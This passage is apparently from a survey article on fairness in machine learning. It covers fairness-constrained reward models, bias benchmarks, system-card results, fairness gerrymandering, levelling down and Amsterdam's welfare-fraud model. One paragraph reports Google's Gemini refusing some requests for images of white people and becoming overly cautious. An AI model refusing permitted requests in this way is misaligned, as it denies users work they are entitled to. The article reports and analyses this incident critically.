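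According to a further theorem, fairness passes from the reward model to the policy. With the same starting model and β, a policy trained on the constrained reward should be no less fair than one trained on the ordinary reward, apart from a small error. In the proof, smaller group differences in reward lead to smaller differences in the policy, but this need not hold when the starting model is biased. Suppose the starting model gives useful answers to 50% of group A and 20% of group B. An ordinary reward model that favours useful answers only for B could quadruple B's odds of getting one, raising its rate to 50%. A reward that treated both groups alike would leave B's rate below A's.

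Another bound, which holds for any reward, is that training can increase the policy's unfairness by at most √(2 × divergence from the starting model). This is reassuring only when the divergence is very small. A divergence of 0.02 already allows an increase of 20 percentage points, and a divergence of 0.5 allows any increase.

The experiments used three small language models. The table shows their bias scores on ambiguous BBQ questions, where zero means no lean towards or away from stereotypes.

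| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy never dropped by more than 2 points. But the researchers compared their results with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from PRISM itself. They also used the reward model only to choose among multiple-choice options. They didn't train a new policy on it, so the results don't show whether such a policy would also be fair.

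In another test, the reward model picked the best of ten free-text answers to prompts that mentioned people's identities. This cut Gemma's average toxicity to between 19% and 46% of its level without selection, but toxicity for the other two models stayed above 90% of their levels without selection.

### Other training methods

Allam (2024) took a simpler approach, showing the model biased and unbiased answers and training it to prefer the unbiased ones. Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead trained a reward model to score bias. Demir and colleagues point out that both methods judge each answer alone. Cautious advice about a pay rise may look acceptable on its own even if the model gives it only to women.

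Irpan and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a prompt containing biasing information as they would to a clean version without it. This is the training equivalent of asking a blinded copy of the model. The method requires a clean version of the prompt that the model answers well, and matching the clean response too closely can penalise harmless changes, such as a different pronoun.

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who defies a stereotype. The researchers paired biased statements with responses that applied one of the exercises, and trained three models on 500 such examples plus 100 ordinary ones. Training alone reduced bias only modestly. Most of the improvement came from asking the model to revise its first answer using an exercise, and on two of the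 three models, revision without any training ranked best across five bias tests. The training set was tiny, so this is weak evidence against training in general, but it suggests that a few hundred good examples are not enough.

### When a person's group should matter

Treating everyone the same is sometimes wrong. US law requires men but not women to register for a possible military draft, so a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer about registration misinforms some of them. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 questions across eight scenarios to test whether models recognise such cases. They separate questions of fact, such as who must register for the draft, from questions of value, such as whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl a terrorist. They put tests based on statistical associations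 in a third category, because each of the three kinds needs its own interpretation and remedy.

The tests score a model separately on questions where it should treat groups differently and questions where it should treat them equally. A model that always treats groups alike would get all the equal-treatment questions right and all the others wrong. Across ten models, Wang and colleagues found that recognising differences was a different skill from those that existing bias tests measure, and that common methods of reducing bias could weaken that skill.

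In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot responded to requests for German soldiers of 1943 with pictures that included a Black man and an Asian woman in uniform, and it refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended the generation of images of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious. The tuning addressed a real problem, since image models can produce too little variety. Showing different kinds of people is reasonable when someone asks for a picture of a doctor, but it was a mistake to apply the same correction to a request about a particular army in a particular year.

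Demir and colleagues tried to avoid this by labelling each pair of prompts before training:

| Label | Pairs | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give both people the same help | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the person's group | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned the labels under a policy written with domain experts. Many of the labels are open to dispute. For example, the researchers counted as invariant a prompt from a user who mentioned being Black and asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model trained with Response Matching suggested free workshops run by Black-led organisations, which some users would welcome, but it also produced doubtful statistics about the saving habits of Black people. The researchers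 decided to publish the pairs without their scoring rules to avoid presenting their own judgements as the correct ones.

In a second experiment, they trained on invariant pairs, dependent pairs, and prompts that mentioned no one's group, but applied the fairness objectives only to the invariant pairs. The judges' scores for dependent pairs fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to the starting model's under the two fairness objectives tested, Reward Symmetrization and the transformed method. Scores for agnostic pairs improved whichever set of rules the judges used.

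The researchers conclude that the model learned when to use a person's group. But on Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions that require distinguishing between groups, the model trained with the transformed method gave fewer correct answers than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. It may therefore have learned to treat people equally in some cases where it shouldn't. The DiscrimEval gap also grew as large as it did under ordinary GRPO, so mixing the data removed one benefit of training on invariant pairs alone.

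The developer of a general-purpose model cannot label every request in advance. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system with so many uses. They propose setting out the steps that companies building or deploying a model must each follow instead. An employer that uses a chatbot to screen applicants knows that gender should not affect the result, but the model's developer may not know that anyone is using it for hiring.

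### What the laboratories report

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports results on BBQ. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The ambiguous version doesn't give the answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". The other version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember people's names.

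| Model | Accuracy, answer in text | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, answer in text | Bias, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 89.9% | 100% | −0.91% | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 100% | −2.00% | 0.02% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.1% | 99.9% | −1.84% | 0.10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 98.6% | 1.77% | 0.55% |

These models almost never guess from a stereotype when the text leaves the answer open. They make far more mistakes when the text states the answer, and Sonnet 5 gets more than a quarter of those questions wrong. The negative scores reflect mild over-correction. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is slightly more likely to reply "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one.

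BBQ is the only test of demographic bias in the card's section on bias. Demir and colleagues' results show how much such a test can miss, and BBQ scores also depend on wording. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested eight smaller models and found that bias was on average twice as large on BBQ's negatively worded questions as on the others. BBQ also leaves little room to detect further improvement on its ambiguous questions, which make up half of the test, because every answer to them was already correct.

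Anthropic tests political bias in free text with 1,350 pairs of requests for help written from opposing political sides. A Claude model checks whether both sides receive answers of similar depth and quality. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and refused 2.1% of requests, compared with 94.9% and 5.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company trains Claude to have character traits that help it stay even-handed. The paired design resembles Meta's and could work for race or gender too, although a grader from the same family of models may miss some of the biases it shares with them.

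OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 includes an evaluation of "first-person fairness", or how a chatbot treats its own users. The method comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to compare free-text answers to users with different names and look for harmful stereotypes. This method is closer to how people use chatbots than a multiple-choice test is. But Demir and colleagues note that it applies the same standard to every task, whether or not the user's group should affect the answer.

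## How a model can satisfy a fairness criterion and still be unfair

In Demir and colleagues' experiments, one chatbot's fairness penalty stayed close to zero even though it described an executive's job differently for men and women. Any model trained to meet a written criterion can fail in a similar way. A criterion fixes a few numbers, such as two acceptance rates. Training then selects the rule with the fewest errors among those that produce these numbers, even if that rule treats people badly in a way the numbers don't measure.

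This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) argues that fairness measures are particularly sensitive to it. A large gap between two groups' error rates may be a good sign that something is wrong with a model, but once training has removed the gap, its absence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

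### Harm hidden inside averages

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population that is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women of each race. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every Black woman and every white man. It accepts 50% of each race and each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex even though it rejects everyone in two of the four subgroups.

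Ordinary training can produce this rule, even though it looks contrived. Suppose there are 100 applicants from each of the four groups, and the model's only inputs are their race and sex.

| Group | Positive labels | Fewest errors | Fewest errors with equal rates by race and by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 70 | Accept | Accept |
| White women | 60 | Accept | Accept |
| White men | 60 | Accept | Reject |
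| Black women | 20 | Reject | Reject |
| Total errors | | 130 | 150 |

Without a constraint, the model accepts all the white applicants but only half the Black ones, and all the men but only half the women. Let a, b, c and d be the acceptance rates of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Equal rates by race require a + b = c + d, and equal rates by sex require a + c = b + d. Together these give b = c and a = d. White men must be accepted at the same rate as Black women, and Black men at the same rate as white women, but the two rates can differ. Rejecting all the white men and Black women causes 80 errors and accepting them all causes 120, so the trained model rejects them. Both gaps fall from 50 points to zero, but Black women are still rejected and white men now are too.

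Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites later experiments in which reweighting, adversarial debiasing and adjustments after training often met a criterion for each attribute alone but substantially violated it for combinations of attributes.

The obvious remedy is to constrain every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each attribute. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes give 262,144. The reductions algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues keeps a separate multiplier for every limit, which is impractical at that scale. Kearns and colleagues search for the worst-treated subgroup instead, in a game between a Learner and an Auditor:

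1. The Learner trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible.
2. The Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, judged on the average of all the classifiers so far.
3. The Learner adds a cost for decisions that worsen the violations found so far, and trains again.
4. The two repeat these steps until the Auditor finds no violation above the limit. The result is a random mixture of the trained classifiers.

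The second step is itself a learning problem. For demographic parity, the Auditor tries to predict from protected attributes alone who gets accepted. If a simple rule can do this, the people it picks out are a subgroup with an unusual acceptance rate. The Auditor doesn't need the classifier's other inputs, so an outside body could check a lender without seeing its proprietary data.

No fast method is guaranteed to find the worst subgroup, so an audit that finds no unfairness may simply have missed it. In practice, simple regression searched well enough. On a dataset about communities and crime, the algorithm roughly equalised false positive rates across every subgroup that a linear rule on 18 protected attributes could define, and the classifiers were still useful.

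The search has to stop somewhere. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup consisting of everyone it gets wrong, and an auditor who tests thousands of subgroups will find some that look badly treated by chance. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a fairly simple rule can describe. They also multiply each difference by the size of the subgroup:

violation = (subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate|

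In the example by Kearns and colleagues, the violation for Black women is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the population, rejecting every member produces a violation of only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which a limit of 0.01 would allow.

That weakness comes from a shortage of data. Measuring an acceptance rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 people, so for a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants, an employer would need about 40,000 applications. The data needed for a given accuracy on the whole population grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. But someone also has to record those attributes, and few employers know every applicant's religion or disabilities.

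Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every subgroup on a long list. Suppose 1,000 people score 0.7 and 700 of them have positive labels, but only 50 of the 100 Black women among them do. The score is accurate on average but too high for Black women. The multicalibration algorithm finds such a subgroup, moves its members' scores towards the observed rate of 0.5, and repeats until it finds no more large errors.

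These corrections bring the scores closer to the labels, so multicalibration usually makes a model more accurate, while equalising rates often makes it less accurate. Multicalibration needs even more data, because it checks every subgroup separately at each score. With ten bands of scores, a subgroup might need 4,000 people instead of 400. Like ordinary calibration, it allows acceptance rates and error rates to differ between groups.

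### Levelling down

In the hiring example, a rule that rejects all 2,000 applicants satisfies equal opportunity, because the true positive rate is zero in both groups. Training avoids this rule only because the rule contradicts far more labels than the correct one does.

Training that minimizes errors can satisfy a fairness criterion by making the model worse for one group instead of better for the other. Suppose a hospital's model finds 90 of 100 ill patients in group A and 70 of 100 in group B, and the hospital requires the two rates to be equal. To find 20 more ill patients in B, the model would have to flag another 220 people, 200 of them healthy, for a net increase of 180 errors. To find 20 fewer in A, it could stop flagging 30 people, 20 of them ill, for a net increase of only 10 errors. Training therefore chooses the second option. The rates become equal, but the model misses 20 more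 ill patients in A and finds no more in B.

A model can satisfy a fairness criterion by making the better-served group worse off, which is called levelling down. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial training had this effect on high-earning men. Philosophers have long raised levelling down as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), trace it to how developers choose models. The usual criteria require groups to be equal but don't specify at what level. Developers then pick the most accurate model that complies, and levelling down often sacrifices the least accuracy. The paper gives two exceptions: when the search for the best model fails, and when the model is too simple to treat the groups differently.

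Levelling down is less clearly wasteful when the number of places is fixed. A missed diagnosis helps no one, but if an employer has ten jobs, hiring fewer people from one group leaves more jobs for the other.

Reducing a gap between groups can make a large neural network less accurate for all of them, which is worse than levelling down. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's true positive rates. As they strengthened the penalty, the difference shrank, but accuracy fell for every group, including the one the model already served worst. Many other fairness methods used in computer vision had the same effect.

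One explanation for why a fairness penalty can fail on new images is that large networks memorise their training labels, which leaves almost no gap between groups on the training images for the penalty to correct. The gap on new images comes almost entirely from how well the network generalises to each group. The penalty can still disturb training, and a noisier model often has a smaller gap.

Suppose a model has true positive rates of 95% for one group and 85% for another. Replacing a random 40% of its decisions with coin tosses would lower the rates to 77% and 71%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 6, but both groups would be much worse off. A paper that reported only the gap and the overall accuracy would make this look like an ordinary trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Zietlow and colleagues recommend also reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group.

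They also tried to improve that group's results directly. Their method uses held-out images to find the group on which the model performs worst, then uses an image generator to create more varied training examples of that group. It was the only method they tested that improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups. It needs a generator that can produce realistic, correctly labeled examples, which is easier for faces than for, say, employment histories.

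*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes a more general remedy, which is to require a minimum level of performance in every group. In the variation of the hiring example where only 150 of B's 500 applicants passed the test, equal opportunity led the algorithm to reject some of A's passers to bring A's true positive rate down to B's 63%. If the employer instead required a true positive rate of at least 60% in each group, the algorithm would accept all of A's passers and 95% of B's.

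If a hospital required a true positive rate of at least 95% for a group, the model would stop at 95% because that is the easiest way to meet the minimum. Whoever sets the minimum is therefore also deciding how well the model will serve the group. A model could also meet the minimum by classifying everyone as positive, so the hospital would need to limit false alarms too.

Another approach is to improve results for whichever group has the worst ones:

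minimise over f: the highest error rate of f in any group

Min-max fairness means making the highest error rate of any group as low as possible. It resembles the principle in political philosophy that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. A common way to pursue it is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gives each group a weight, raises the weight of the group with the highest loss after each step, and trains on the weighted loss. Making the better-served group worse off never lowers the highest error rate, so this method doesn't reward levelling down. If the network memorises its training data, the developer has to set the weights using held-out data instead.

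Min-max fairness depends heavily on the labels. On the employer's files, group B has the highest recorded error, and rejecting everyone in B lowers that error, so a model trained this way would reject all of B.

### Picking people to meet a target

A rule can also treat two groups equally while choosing badly within one of them. Favier and Calders (2024), in *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, describe an employer who has to hire equal numbers of men and women, and who hires the five best men but picks five women at random. The most qualified women lose out. The women who are hired will probably perform less well than the men, which may seem to confirm the prejudice the target was meant to counteract.

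A cynical employer might select people in this arbitrary way on purpose. Favier and Calders prove that, under certain conditions, doing so can also be the mathematically best way to satisfy a fairness metric, even if nobody asked for arbitrary selection. They derive this from the mathematics of dividing a cake among people who value different parts of it.

With accurate scores and a target for equal hiring rates, training would normally choose the five best women, because that makes fewer mistakes. Other criteria are less safe. Suppose an employer requires equal precision, meaning that the people it hires must turn out to be suitable equally often in both groups. Its model scores everyone accurately:

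| Applicants | Number | Chance of being suitable | Fewest errors | Fewest errors with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 300 | 70% | Accept all | Accept all |
| Group 2, stronger | 100 | 100% | Accept all | Accept 50 |
| Group 2, weaker | 150 | 60% | Accept all | Accept all |

Accepting everyone gives a precision of 70% in group 1 and 76% in group 2. Precision in group 1 can't be raised, so equalizing the two means lowering it in group 2. The way to do this with the fewest rejections is to turn away 50 people who are certain to be suitable while hiring all 150 who have a 60% chance of being suitable. Precision is then 70% in both groups, but none of the criterion's statistics show that 50 suitable people were rejected.

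Favier and Calders recommend first estimating each person's score as accurately as possible, then adjusting the threshold for each group. With thresholds, nobody can lose a place to a lower-scoring member of their own group. In this example, no threshold achieves equal precision without rejecting an entire group, which is a good reason for the employer to reconsider the criterion. This advice works only if the scores are informative for each group. If a model's scores for women are mostly noise, picking the five highest-scoring women is close to picking at random.

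### When the population or the use changes

A gap between groups depends on who is in the groups as well as on the model. In the hiring example, accepting everyone who passes gives equal acceptance rates because half of each group passes. If the employer opened an office in a city where 50% of A's applicants and 30% of B's passed, the same rule would produce a gap of 20 percentage points.

Black, Gillis and Hall measured this effect in *D-Hacking*. They trained four kinds of model to reduce the gap in favourable predictions between groups, then tested them on a different population. One dataset was mortgage applications from two areas of Boston, and the other was census records of income.

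| Gap between groups | Mortgages, original area | Mortgages, other area | Income, original population | Income, changed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8% | 12.1% | 7.8% | 10.2% |
| Logistic regression | 8.7% | 30.6% | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| Random forest | 1.0% | 5.9% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 11.5% |

The gap grew in all eight cases. On the mortgage data, all four models were more accurate in the new area than in the original one. Logistic regression's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 91.8% while its gap more than tripled, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

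Black and colleagues also cite Ding and colleagues, who trained models on census data from one US state and tested them in another. Accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall. Giguere and colleagues found that models trained with common fairness software, and even with some methods designed for changing populations, mostly did not stay fair after the population changed.

Since fairness varies this much, a company could choose the test that makes its model look fairest. Black and colleagues call this d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. Even choosing among random splits of the same data can be enough. The mortgage model with the largest average gap, about 20%, had a gap of only 6.7% on its best split.

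Using a model for a new purpose can affect its fairness as much as using it on a new population. Suppose a school's model is more likely to wrongly identify pupils as struggling if they belong to a particular group. Those errors may benefit the group if the school uses the model to offer free tutoring, but they harm the group if the school uses it to decide who can't take advanced classes, even though the measured gap is the same.

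### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for detecting incorrect welfare applications, met the city's fairness criterion in testing but not in use. It is unusually well documented. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use. Amsterdam released its code and documents when journalists asked for them. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

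The city had good reason to worry about fairness. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, which led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, caseworkers review welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes joint reporting by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworkers' first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of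 cases and save €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 features, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider population. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

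In this case, being flagged is the unfavourable decision. The city chose to equalise the "false positive share", the percentage of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (the city's criterion) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
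| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was unfair to Dutch applicants by the last measure and to non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city argued that its criterion spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, but a model can meet the criterion while wrongly flagging a larger share of the innocent members of a group with many positive labels. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were labelled investigation-worthy. If the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged had fallen to 13.70%, matching the Dutch share, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants.

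The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. But when the city checked its caseworkers, it found that they made more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals.

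Data scientists then reweighted the training data, much as Kamiran and Calders recommend. Among cases worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. In testing, this nearly equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But it also widened the gap in the share of flagged people who were innocent, and made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than others. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned in a letter that the model could still discriminate against groups such as migrant women.

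In March 2022, a council representing welfare recipients called for the city to abandon the project, but the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. In its national Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications and ran from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

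In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged parents more often than people without children, a difference the city had not checked for. Investigations rose, and flagged cases were hardly more likely to contain errors than those the caseworkers used to select. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because positive labels were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but would not necessarily have removed the differences between groups.

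Staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Project manager Paul de Koning acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The case is good evidence that passing a fairness test before launch does not guarantee fair results afterwards. It doesn't show why the bias changed direction. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the bias by sex also reversed, and nobody reweighted the data by sex. The applicants may have changed since the earlier test, or the differences may be partly due to chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 72 of 800 men and 88 of 800 women in the pilot, the rate for women would have been 22% higher, but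 a gap at least that large would occur by chance almost one time in five. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures when it ran the journalists' tests.

The pilot also does not show that caseworkers are fairer. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' first check, so there was no current human record to compare it with. According to the joint investigation, however, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Either way, the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.
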